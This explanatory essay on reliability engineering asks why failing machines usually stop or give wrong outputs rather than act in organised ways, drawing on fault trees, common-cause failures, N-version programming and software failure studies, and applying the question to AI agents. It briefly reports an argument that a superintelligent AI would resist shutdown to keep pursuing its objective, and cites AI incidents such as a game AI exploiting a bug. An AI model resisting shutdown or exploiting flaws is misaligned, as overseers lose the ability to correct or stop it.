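# Simple and complex failures in engineered systems: which are common and which carry the risk

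## What is a simple failure, and what is a complex one?

Reliability engineering studies how, and how often, systems such as robot arms, aircraft computers and web servers break down. One rule of thumb is that a broken robot arm jams or swings wildly and hits something, but does not leave the building and steal a car. That would take a long series of correct actions (find the door, cross the car park, open the lock, start the engine), and a worn gearbox or a bug in the arm's program produces none of these actions.

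The claim is that a failing machine or program nearly always stops, freezes or gives a plainly wrong output, and almost never carries out an organised series of wrong actions. This covers how often each kind of failure happens, not how much damage it does. A simple failure, such as a robot arm swinging wildly, can still kill someone.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, although the words are interchangeable in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out a minimum consensus on the terms. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a wrong part of the system's state that may later lead to a failure. A fault is the cause, or presumed cause, of an error, such as a cracked part, a software bug or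 a wrong setting.

A typing mistake in one formula of a billing program is a fault. It lies dormant until somebody runs the formula, which puts a wrong number in memory. That wrong number is an error. If the program prints it on an invoice, the customer sees a failure. Many errors never cause failures, because the program overwrites the wrong number before anything uses it or a duplicate calculation catches it. A record of failures therefore undercounts faults, probably unevenly, since good checks stop some kinds of fault from causing failures more often than others.

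Avižienis and colleagues also note that a system can meet its written specification exactly and still fail, because the specification left something out. People may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences.

### Three measures of complexity

Much of the confusion around the claim comes from the word "complex", which can describe a failure's causes, its course or the resulting behaviour.

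On the side of causes, what counts is the number of conditions that must coincide. A lamp that goes out because the bulb burned through needed one condition. A lamp that goes out because the mains failed while the backup battery was flat needed two. (Reliability engineers call a smallest set of faults that together bring a system down a minimal cut set.)

A failure's length is the number of steps between the fault and the final damage, and its spread is the number of other machines or people involved in the chain of events.

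Behaviour can be more or less organised. Wrong actions are organised when each one prepares the next and together they lead towards a result that nobody intended. Harm can be widespread without being organised, as when a fire spreads through a town.

A hypothetical warehouse robot illustrates how much these measures can differ. The robot carries shelves along marked aisles until its position sensor fails and the reading freezes at the last value. In the mildest version, which is a simple failure by any measure, the control program checks for a reading that stays still while the wheels turn, so the robot halts and a warning light comes on.

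Without the check, the robot drives past its stop and keeps sending its frozen position to the program that directs traffic for the whole fleet. That program reserves a square of floor that the robot left long ago, and it routes other robots through the aisle where the robot really is. Two of them hit it. The wreck blocks the aisle, the rest of the fleet takes detours, and by the afternoon the packing stations have nothing to pack. The cause is still one dead sensor and a missing check, but the chain of events is long and involves forty machines. None of it is organised, because the fleet's behaviour can't be described as working towards a goal.

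A failure can also require many conditions and still produce simple behaviour. If the robot has a backup camera and a set of floor markers, it loses its position only when the sensor dies, the camera lens is dirty and the markers have worn away, all in the same aisle. That takes three conditions, and the robot just stands still. In an organised failure, the robot might instead collect the most expensive stock, take it to the loading bay and file a false dispatch note for each crate. It is hard to see how a dead position sensor could cause that.

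A simple failure needs one or two conditions and appears as a stop, a freeze or a plainly wrong output. A multi-step failure needs several events, often in a particular order. The fleet jam had a simple cause but unfolded in several steps, and cases like it make it necessary to say which measure is being used. The car-theft claim is mainly about organisation, so figures on how many conditions trigger a failure support it only indirectly.

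Real machines can also fail in ways that look simple but have complex causes. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes bursting in adaptive controllers, which are control devices that keep re-estimating a model of the machine they steer. During a long smooth run, the controller gets too little varied input to estimate the model well. The estimates drift, and the machine suddenly starts to oscillate. The oscillation supplies varied input again, so the estimates recover and the machine settles. No part has broken, and an onlooker sees only the shaking, not the gradual drift in the estimates that caused it.

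Williams and Yampolskiy also take up a distinction from the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984). In component failure accidents, which are more common, a part breaks and the operators can follow what happens next. In system accidents, tightly connected parts interact in ways the operators cannot follow at the time. Perrow's distinction concerns how an accident unfolds, so a system accident can confuse every operator without involving any organised behaviour.

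### What a failure looks like from outside

Engineers also sort failures by what an observer sees. The mildest class is stopping, where the output freezes or ceases, as when the warehouse robot stands motionless in the aisle. In an omission failure, the machine skips some actions or messages and performs the rest, as when the robot misses every tenth pick. In a timing failure, it acts too early or too late, as when the robot lowers a shelf a second too soon. The last class is arbitrary failure, where the output can be anything and may even differ from one observer to the next. For example, the robot might report one position to the traffic program and another to the robot behind it.

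Stopping is the easiest class of failure to tolerate, and engineers design systems to fail that way, which is part of the reason broken machines jam. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-stop if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, only halts.

A part that fails partially can do more harm than one that fails completely. *A Byzantine failure in the real world*, by Lianza and Snook, describes an outage on 2 November 2020 at Cloudflare, a company that runs network services for websites. One network switch stopped passing on part of its traffic for six minutes. If it had failed completely, its partner would have taken over. Instead, the machines in a coordinating cluster had conflicting information about which of them they could reach. The cluster's protocol is designed for machines that supply either accurate information or none, and the cluster stopped accepting new data. Other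 software then automatically promoted a new main database, and a separate defect forced a rebuild of all that database's copies. Customers had trouble for six hours and 33 minutes. Lianza and Snook first called the switch fault Byzantine, but later accepted a correction from other specialists that "omission" describes it better.

Arbitrary failures are usually called "Byzantine", a name that comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on an attack although some of them may be traitors. In *Murphy Was an Optimist*, Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, defines a Byzantine fault for working designers as any fault that presents different symptoms to different observers. Driscoll warns that the word does not mean "bizarre". These faults are dangerous because they interfere with agreement, which systems with duplicate parts need to decide which part to trust.

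### A cracked diode on the Space Shuttle

NASA's *System Agreement Failures* describes a case involving the Space Shuttle's four main computers, which ran in parallel and compared results. On 13 May 2008, during fuel loading for mission STS-124, computer 4's results began to differ from those of the other three. Three seconds later, computer 2's results differed from all the others. During troubleshooting, the remaining two also diverged, so no two computers' results matched, even though all four computers were healthy.

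The fault was in a separate box that sends data to all four computers. A diode in its data link had cracked right through, and the gap made it behave like a capacitor, so some of the pulses on the line were too small. Receivers vary slightly in sensitivity with manufacture, temperature and supply voltage, so some computers registered a weak pulse that others missed. As the crack widened, more receivers missed it.

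The safeguards then removed good computers instead of the faulty box. Goodloe and Pike describe in *Toward Monitoring Fault-Tolerant Embedded Systems* how the computers' voting scheme dropped computer 4 and then computer 2 from the working set, after which the flight rules required shutting both down. The faulty box stayed in service until engineers halted the work and replaced it.

This failure required only a cracked diode and a voting scheme that could not handle such a fault, which is close to the minimum number of conditions. NASA puts most of the blame on the scheme, since four computers with correct algorithms were enough to survive the fault. The failure spread through the whole system, but the outcome was not organised, because the four receivers were only reading a weak pulse in different ways.

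Engineers regard Byzantine failures as rare, and many designs do not guard against them. Goodloe and Pike speculate that the Shuttle's designers thought them too improbable to justify the extra complexity. That choice can be reasonable, because protection requires more hardware. The added parts can themselves break, so a guard against a rare fault can make ordinary faults more frequent. Lianza and Snook argue similarly that in software, a simple protocol with a known but rare weakness is often safer than a complicated one that is hard to debug.

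Driscoll rejects this view for safety-critical systems, which usually have to keep the probability of failure below a limit between one in ten million and one in a billion per hour. He estimates that a designer halfway through a career has less than 5,000 hours of hands-on experience with the real system. That designer would have about a one in twenty chance of having seen a failure that occurs once in 100,000 hours, which is a hundred times too often even for the laxer limit. An experienced engineer's "that can't happen" is therefore weak evidence about events this rare. Goodloe and Pike add that Byzantine faults are often transient and hard to reproduce, which leads engineers to underestimate them further. Both positions are probably right for their own systems, because a web service can survive six hours of disruption and an aircraft in flight cannot.

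### Independence, redundancy and AI agents

Two failures are independent when one does not make the other more likely. Redundancy means having spare parts or duplicate systems so that a single fault does not cause a failure. It works only to the extent that the duplicates fail independently. A second sensor does not help if the same cause disables both. Driscoll describes a military system with three redundant trays of electronics inside one "bullet-proof" enclosure. A capacitor in one tray exploded, and sharp pieces of its plastic casing went through the other two trays and disabled them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail from one shared cause.

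An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools over many steps to complete a task. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a long essay on the risks of AI, emphasizes feedback, in which an agent acts on the world, observes the effects and uses them to choose its next action. An arm that repeats one fixed weld does not do this. An agent that is working properly already produces long series of actions that fit together, so the car-theft argument does not automatically apply to software that pursues goals.

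### Who has applied the claim to robots and AI

The claim has no clear originator and is best treated as a working generalisation, though a few writers have come close to it. Popular Science's *The Looming Threat of Artificial Unintelligence* imagines an armed robot that malfunctions and opens fire on a crowded market, then adds, "The risk here isn't that glitches will metastasize into uprisings." Its concern is isolated killings for which nobody is held responsible. The imagined failure is simple but not harmless, because the robot's aiming software works very well.

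Scientific American's *System Crashes Will Forestall the Robot Apocalypse* argues that machines are too unreliable to take over. The essay followed the DARPA Robotics Challenge, where most robots could not get out of a parked car. It cites the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's point that the time between system failures has hardly changed in 40 years, so a conquered human race would need only to wait for the next crash. This argument concerns how often machines stop, and is only loosely related to what they do while they are running. Bundy (2016), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, denies that the threat comes from machines that are too smart. In Bundy's view, a diagnosis program may harm a patient whose disease is outside its competence, but such blunders do not endanger humanity.

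Nintil's essay collects objections from well-known sceptics about AI risk, including Steven Pinker and Ted Chiang, but the broken-machine argument is not among these objections. They are mostly about what intelligence is and whether a machine could keep improving itself.

One early count gives the claim some support. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures and found some degree of malicious intent in eight. In six of those, the intent was human. In the other two, the software could be considered malicious because its goals put it in conflict with others. A video-game AI exploited a bug to overpower human players, and Wikipedia bots fought each other with competing edits. The count dates from 2021, before AI agents were in wide use, and a database of reported incidents is not a random sample.

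The main objection also concerns programs with goals. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* argues that a superintelligent machine would try to prevent people from switching it off, because it could not achieve the objective they gave it once it was off. The machine could do this even if none of its parts had broken.

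## Why should simple failures be more common?

Two arguments support the rule. The first is that failures with a single cause should be the most frequent, because other failures need several faults to coincide. This argument covers only causes, so it can't by itself rule out the robot arm that steals a car. A less formal argument, about how much a broken mechanism can still do, addresses that case.

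### Counting combinations of faults

Engineers draw a fault tree to find out which faults can bring a system down. They put the unwanted outcome at the top and work backwards to its causes through OR gates and AND gates. Any one of the causes below an OR gate is enough to produce the event above it, while all the causes below an AND gate must occur together. Tracing every route down to individual faults gives the system's minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of faults that can cause the outcome. The number of faults in a set is its order.

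*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, analyses a pressure tank system with 16 basic faults. Five of these faults can each bring the system down alone. The system also fails if any of a group of eight faults occurs together with any of a group of three, which adds 24 pairs.

The list therefore has nearly five times as many pairs as single faults, but the pairs add far less to the probability of failure. If each fault has a probability of 0.001 and the faults are independent, a given pair has a probability of 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. All 24 pairs together contribute 0.000024, against 0.005 from the five single faults, so single faults make up 99.5% of the total.

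The same sum works for a system of any size. Take n parts, each of which is broken at a given moment with a small probability p, independently of the others. C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k parts out of n. Only some of these combinations bring the system down, and f_k is the share that do. (It leaves out any combination that contains a smaller fatal one, because the smaller one already counts.) All k parts of a given combination are broken with probability p^k. The expected number of fatal combinations of order k at any moment is then about

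C(n,k) × f_k × p^k

Suppose a system has 100 parts, each part fails independently with probability p = 0.001, and one in ten combinations of each size is fatal. Ten parts can then cause system failure on their own, and together they add about 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 to its probability. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 495 are fatal and add about 0.0005. Of the 161,700 possible triples, 16,170 are fatal but add only about 0.000016. Single faults make up about 95% of the total, although they are only ten of the more than 16,000 fatal combinations of up to three parts.

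Adding the contributions like this slightly overstates the probability that the system is down, because two fatal combinations can be active at the same time. Vesely and colleagues put the error within 10% when the total is below 0.1, and the total here is about 0.0105.

Analysts apply the same logic in practice. Vesely and colleagues describe the contribution of triples and larger sets as "generally negligible" next to singles and pairs, and say analysts often compute only sets of up to two or three failures, partly to save computer time. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) mentions fault trees with more than a million minimal cut sets. For trees of that size, analysts use programs that discard every set with a probability below a cutoff, such as one in a trillion. These analyses can't be evidence that complex failures are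 rare, because the analysts assumed it from the start.

### When pairs overtake single faults

Dividing the contribution of pairs by the contribution of single faults shows how far the result depends on the numbers chosen:

[n(n−1)/2 × f_2 × p²] ÷ [n × f_1 × p] = (n−1)p/2 × f_2/f_1

In the 100-part system, (n−1)p/2 is 0.0495 and the shares f_1 and f_2 are equal, so fatal pairs are about a twentieth as frequent as fatal single faults. Fatal pairs become more common than fatal single faults when (n−1)p × f_2/f_1 exceeds two. If the shares are equal, this happens when more than about two parts are broken at any given time. At p = 0.001, the system would need just over 2,000 parts.

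However, size alone may not be enough, because the share f_2 tends to fall as a system grows. Most parts of a large machine do not interact. A failed reading lamp, for example, does not make a worn brake pad more dangerous. If each part forms a fatal pair with only m others, however large the system, then f_2 is m/(n−1) and the ratio becomes mp/(2f_1), which does not depend on the number of parts. A machine can then grow a hundredfold without pairs becoming more common relative to single faults, provided that the new parts form no more fatal pairs each than the old ones.

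Reducing f_1 has more effect. But if the 100-part system has just one critical part left, that part still contributes 0.001, about twice as much as all 495 fatal pairs together. In a system of this size, pairs contribute more than single parts only once the designers have removed the last single point of failure.

Parts also differ widely in how often they fail, so simple failures are not always more common than complex ones. Vesely and colleagues reproduce failure rates from an earlier reactor safety study, including a 3 in 100 chance that an emergency diesel generator fails to start and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a circuit breaker fails to operate. If two generators fail independently, both will fail to start about 9 times in 10,000, which is nearly as often as the single circuit breaker fails. Vesely and colleagues therefore treat the order of a cut set (the number of failures in it) as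 only a rough guide to its importance.

### What redundancy changes

Designers usually deal with a single point of failure by adding a spare. Suppose they duplicate each of the ten critical parts in the 100-part system, and the duplicates fail independently. No single fault is then fatal. The spares create ten new fatal pairs, each consisting of a part and its spare, but these add only 0.00001 to the total. The total still falls about twentyfold, from 0.0105 to 0.0005, and pairs now make up about 97% of it.

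Fatal pairs of faults now make up a larger share of failures because designers removed nearly all the other kinds, though the pairs themselves have hardly become more frequent. The same effect should appear in accident records. A cheap appliance with no backup components will mostly fail from one fault, whereas failures in a heavily protected system should look like unlucky combinations of faults. Someone who reads only investigations of accidents in well-protected systems could easily conclude that complex failures are normal.

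### Faults with a shared cause

The twentyfold improvement depends entirely on the failures being independent. Vesely and colleagues warn that independence is the most favourable case for pairs and larger sets, and that the true probabilities may be much higher. Where a system has no single points of failure left, they consider the calculated figure useful for comparing designs but not for estimating how often the system will fail.

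The most common correction is the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the fraction of a part's failures that come from a cause shared with its duplicates, and the model assumes that such a cause disables all of them. For a part with one duplicate, the probability that both are down is

βp + ((1−β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers two independent faults at once. If p is again 0.001 and a tenth of faults are shared (a fraction chosen only for illustration), shared causes contribute 0.0001 and independent faults contribute less than 0.000001. The duplicated part then fails about a hundred times as often as it would if all faults were independent.

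Shared causes outweigh independent coincidences once β is larger than about p, which here means one fault in a thousand. Adding more spares doesn't help much. A third copy would cut the independent term from about one in a million to less than one in a billion, but the shared term would stay at 0.0001, so the overall probability would fall by less than 1%.

Stamatelatos and colleagues give a similar calculation for three redundant parts, such as relief valves or hydraulic pumps. If each part has a 0.001 probability of failing, the probability that all three fail independently is one in a billion. If 1% of failures have a shared cause, the probability that all three fail rises to one in a hundred thousand, 10,000 times higher.

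The last row of this table comes from applying the beta-factor model to the ten duplicated parts of the 100-part system. The model assumes that a part shares causes of failure only with its own spare.

| Design | Single faults | Shared causes | Independent pairs | Triples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spares | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.000016 | 0.0105 |
| Ten critical parts duplicated, all faults independent | 0 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.000016 | 0.0005 |
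| Ten critical parts duplicated, a tenth of their faults shared | 0 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.000016 | 0.0015 |

With shared causes included, the spares improve the system about sevenfold instead of twentyfold. About two thirds of failures now come from a single event that disables both a part and its spare. Simple failures are therefore the majority again, even though redundancy removes those caused by one part failing on its own.

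Many shared causes are mundane. Stamatelatos and colleagues mention check valves that workers installed backwards, a mistake that stayed hidden because nobody tested the valves afterwards. Vesely and colleagues give the example of an operator who miscalibrates every sensor in a plant. They recommend labelling each part with attributes such as its manufacturer, location, and sensitivity to floods and earthquakes, so that an analyst can search for minimal cut sets in which every part shares a label. Analysts usually neglect large cut sets, but Vesely and colleagues include them in this search because one flood could make every part fail in a set of four or more that otherwise seems negligible.

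### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan off from the power grid. The emergency diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site. Most of the generators stood in basements, and the water disabled the generators or the switchgear and seawater pumps they relied on. One generator kept working, but it served a different part of the plant. Reactors 1, 2 and 3, which had been running when the earthquake struck, lost the power they needed for cooling, and their cores melted.

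Each of the three had two emergency generators. At the handbook's rate of 3 failures in 100, six independent generators would all fail to start less than once in a billion attempts. The real generators did start, so this isn't an estimate of the accident's probability, but it shows how safe six spares can look when what they have in common is ignored. All six were on a low site next to the sea. The 1981 handbook lists both location and susceptibility to flooding among the shared causes to check.

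The Fukushima accident was close to a simple failure in its causes, since the same earthquake cut the grid connection and caused the tsunami. The accident unfolded over a long time and did enormous damage, but no part of it was organised.

### Independently written programs

Duplicating a program gives no protection against its bugs, because the copy contains the same ones. N-version programming, which Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates to 1978, is meant to avoid shared bugs. Several programmers or teams write a program separately from the same specification, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and the versions fail independently, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

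Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and answered questions about the specification by email to avoid accidentally giving hints in conversation.

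Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers used a different set of tests for each version, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the versions shared. They then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests. Each version had to produce 241 results per input, and any discrepancy counted as a failure.

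Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, but this happened on 1,255. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, too large to be chance. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together.

The discrepancy is much larger when more versions fail together. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates imply that three or more versions would fail together less than once in the million inputs. They did so 704 times, so adding a third or fourth version gave much less protection than independence would predict. But failures of one version alone were still by far the most common, at about 15,200 inputs, compared with 551 on which exactly two failed and 343 on which exactly three did. Frequency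 still falls as the number of failing versions rises, but far more slowly than it would under independence.

Knight and Leveson traced some of the coincidences to misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not with the limited precision of a computer. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs.

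The experiment covered one problem, and the programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines. Most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the result might not extend to other programs, but they also reported that the version by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if versions failed independently, not that it is useless. Proponents of the method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what the experiment involved.

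A better experiment might not settle the question for the most demanding uses. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

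*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. According to Shape of Code, agents from five vendors produced 69 programs from the original specification, 23 in each of three programming languages, and 21 of the 69 failed the acceptance test.

The rest showed the same pattern as the students' programs. If the Pascal programs had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail together on 6 inputs out of a million, but they did so on 426. The expected and actual figures were 6 and 424 for Rust, and 57 and 424 for Python. The similar counts suggest that the shared mistakes came mainly from how the agents read the problem rather than from the language. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus nevertheless found that groups of versions were, on average, more reliable than single programs, so shared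 faults reduce the benefit of redundancy but do not necessarily eliminate it.

Like the flood at Fukushima, a misreading shared by several programmers is a single cause of what looks like several failures, and it produces a plainly wrong output. Some systems stop when their programs disagree, instead of taking a vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals and the lights turn red if the results differ. This works well when only one program is wrong, but it can't detect a mistake that both programs make.

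### Few ways of breaking a machine leave one that works

Everything so far concerns how many faults cause a failure. Why should the resulting behaviour be simple as well?

If a gear in a mechanical clock loses its teeth or the spring snaps, the clock stops. Milder damage may make it run fast or slow. Random damage will almost never turn it into a working thermometer, because a useful mechanism needs many parts with the right shapes in the right positions, and such arrangements are a tiny fraction of all the possible ones. Damage disrupts the clock's arrangement and has no tendency to produce another useful one.

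Fault trees contain a small version of this argument. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider a pipe that runs from a source through two valves to a receiver, and compare the ways in which it can fail. The flow stops if the source runs dry or if either valve blocks it, so any one of three faults is enough. For water to flow when it should not, the source has to supply it and both valves have to let it through, which takes three faults together. If every fault had a probability of 0.001 and all were independent, the unwanted stop would have a probability of 0.003 and the unwanted flow one in a billion. The stop would be three million times as likely. (In practice the two outcomes involve different faults with different probabilities, as Stamatelatos and colleagues point out, so the exact ratio means little.)

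An organised series of actions works only if every step is right. Suppose a faulty robot arm on a mobile base picks its actions at random from a list of 20, and stealing a car takes ten particular actions in the right order. The chance that ten random actions are the right ones is 1 in 20^10, or about one in ten trillion. The arm is far more likely to stop or swing into a wall, because almost any sequence of actions can lead to that.

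This argument is less exact than the count of cut sets, because nobody can list every way of damaging a robot, and the ways that do occur are not equally likely. It is strongest for machines that have to assemble the harmful behaviour from scratch, and much weaker for those that already contain complete working routines. For example, a delivery robot with one wrong digit in an address may drive competently to the wrong house.

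### What both arguments assume

Both arguments multiply small probabilities, which is valid only if the steps are independent. They aren't independent if they share a cause, or if each step makes the next one likely. In the warehouse jam, the frozen sensor made a collision likely, and the collision made a blocked aisle almost certain. If a fault sets off five further steps and each follows the last with probability 0.9, the whole chain happens 59% as often as the first fault. A failure with many steps can therefore still be common if only the first step is unlikely.

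For simple failures to be more common, the probability of each fault also has to be small. At p = 0.1, the 100-part system would have ten broken parts at a time on average, and fatal pairs would outnumber fatal single faults five to one. Even in a system whose parts are mostly reliable, three conditions that each hold a tenth of the time coincide as often as a single one-in-a-thousand fault occurs. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that combinations of frequent and nearly harmless events are often worse for safety than rare single mishaps, contrary to what people tend to expect. Their warning is partly about the size of the harm, which counting failures doesn't measure, since a frozen screen and a meltdown each count as one.

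The last assumption is that nothing selects actions because they lead towards the complex outcome. A worn gearbox can't detect that the arm has reached the car park, so a correct first action doesn't make a correct second action more likely. The one-in-ten-trillion figure for the car theft depends on this assumption. If the arm could detect each correct action and try again after each wrong one, it would need about 20 attempts per step, or 200 in all.

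## What do records of software failures show?

The arithmetic of fault combinations predicts that most failures will have one or two causes, except where designers have already removed those causes. Software is a good place to check this prediction because developers keep records of their bugs and can often rerun a failed program to find out exactly what it takes to make it fail.

### 198 failures in five distributed systems

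A distributed system is a program that runs on many machines at once and should keep working when some of them break. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues examined 198 failures of five widely used distributed systems: the databases Cassandra and HBase, the file system HDFS, the data-processing program MapReduce and the in-memory store Redis. They chose the failures at random from the developers' issue trackers, excluding minor ones and any from before 2010. Two people investigated each failure separately before agreeing on its classification, and the team reproduced 73 of the failures. They counted 48 of the 198 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system or lost their data.

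A single input event was enough to trigger 23% of the failures. Another 50% needed two events, 17% needed three, and the remaining 10% needed four or more. An input event is something a tester could cause on purpose, such as starting a service, writing to a file, changing a setting or disconnecting a machine. Most of these failures were found on large clusters, but 84% can occur on one or two machines and 98% on three or fewer.

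Nearly three quarters of the failures therefore had simple causes, needing only one or two conditions. Yuan and colleagues still call the failures "relatively complex" because they look at them from a tester's point of view. More than three quarters needed at least two events, and in 88% of those the order of the events mattered. The events also had to be specific, such as a write to a particular block of data, and 38% of the failures occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time. A tester who doesn't already know the short sequence of events that triggers a failure has to search an enormous number of ordered combinations.

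One of the HDFS failures took three routine events, none of which does any harm alone. First, a user uploads a block of data while only one storage machine is running, so the central server puts the block, at version 100, on a list of blocks that need a second copy. The user then adds to the block, and the storage machine raises its version number to 101, but a bug leaves the old number on the server's list. Finally, a second storage machine starts up. The server tells the first machine to send it version 100, which no longer exists, so the copy fails every time. The block never gets its second copy, and one broken disk could destroy it.

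This is roughly what we should expect from well-tested software. Developers constantly test reads, writes and restarts, so a bug that a single common event can trigger rarely reaches users. When a single event was enough to cause a failure, it often involved a new or rarely used feature, or the bug depended on timing.

### What the broken systems did

The same study recorded what users or operators saw when each system failed:

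| Symptom | All failures | Catastrophic failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected termination | 74 | 17 |
| Incorrect result | 44 | 1 |
| Data loss or potential data loss | 40 | 19 |
| Hung system | 23 | 9 |
| Severe performance degradation | 12 | 2 |
| Resource leak or exhaustion | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 198 | 48 |

Almost half of the failures (97) were a stop or a hang, and another 44 were wrong results. This table is more useful than the count of input events for studying organised wrong behaviour, because it describes what the systems did rather than what triggered the failures. Nothing in it resembles a series of actions that work towards a goal. Yuan and colleagues weren't looking for such behaviour, and an unusual case could have been recorded as an "incorrect result", but they would probably have commented on a database that pursued a goal of its own.

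In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected and signalled an error that need not have been fatal, but the code meant to handle it was wrong. Only 25% of the other failures involved bad error handling. All five systems are built to survive the loss of a machine, so taking the whole service down usually required a second fault, in the code that responds to the first. Redundancy should produce this shift from single faults to pairs of faults.

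The second fault was often obvious. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the error-handling code was empty or only logged the error, shut down the entire cluster in response to an overly broad class of errors, or contained a note such as "TODO" where the developer had meant to add code later. One of these unfinished handlers took down a MapReduce cluster of 4,000 machines after a rare restart of its central manager, and the user who reported it had to log in to each machine to kill the leftover processes. In a further 23%, the handler was so wrong that any test that ran it would have exposed the mistake.

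The remaining 34% were harder to foresee. In one HDFS failure, a user's machine had faulty memory, so nearly every block it read looked damaged. It reported each of these copies to the central server, as it should. The server followed its normal routine for damaged data. It accepted the reports without checking them and marked one good copy after another as damaged, until it listed the blocks as unrecoverable for all users.

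Yuan and colleagues also wrote Aspirator, a program that searches code for the three trivial patterns. They estimate that it could have prevented a third of the catastrophic failures in the four systems written in Java. It found 121 new bugs and 379 instances of bad practice in nine distributed systems or components. Developers had confirmed or fixed 143 of these findings by the time of publication.

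### The interaction rule

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had asked a similar question some years earlier about a program's input values. Some failures need only one condition, such as a pressure below 10, while others need several at once. A medical device in their records failed under a combination of two conditions, an altitude setting of zero metres and a flow rate below 2.2 litres per minute. Most software failures need one or two such conditions, and progressively fewer need three or more. This finding is known as the interaction rule. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, nobody had investigated combinations of more than two conditions before NIST began its work in 1999.

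Wallace and Kuhn (2001) collected the first data from 15 years of medical device recalls by the US Food and Drug Administration. One or two conditions explained 97% of the failures they could classify, and the most complex failure needed four. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo) added 329 error reports from a large scientific database under development at NASA and compared them with earlier results for the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) extended the comparison to network security software and a module of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The table gives the cumulative percentage of failures by number of conditions. Its last row, from Yuan and colleagues, counts input events instead of values.

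| Software | 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| Collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |
| Distributed systems (input events) | 23 | 73 | 90 | 95 | not reported | not reported |

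The collision-avoidance figures deserve the least weight, because researchers planted those bugs. In every other row, at least 62% of the failures needed only one or two conditions. But in the browser, the network software and the distributed systems, more failures needed exactly two conditions than needed one.

No failure in NIST's data needed more than six conditions to trigger it. Kuhn (2016) reports in *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing* that this still held after several more data sets were added, including one for the database MySQL. Simple triggers can also cause very expensive failures. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo mention the first Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost in 1996 after a number conversion in its software failed because the rocket had a higher horizontal velocity than its predecessor. On the warship USS *Yorktown*, a zero in one database field caused a division by zero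 that crashed the local network and disabled the ship.

The limit of six conditions is less certain than the general shape of the distribution. Only 109 of the 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices contained enough information to count the conditions, and the rest may well include the failures that were hardest to understand. A failure that required eight conditions would be difficult to reproduce, so such counts would tend to miss it. On the other hand, some browser and server reports didn't make clear which of the listed conditions were necessary, and the researchers counted them all, which exaggerates the complexity of those failures.

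NIST also counted each failure as a combination of values that hold at one moment. Kuhn and colleagues caution that testing combinations may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. Most of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied depended on such sequences. Kuhn and colleagues cite tests of the Remote Agent, an experimental program that planned operations for a NASA spacecraft without human help. Testing every pair of input values found over 80% of two types of bug in its planning software, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. These results were an early sign that findings from databases and medical pumps may not fully apply to programs that make and follow plans.

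### How testing changes the mix

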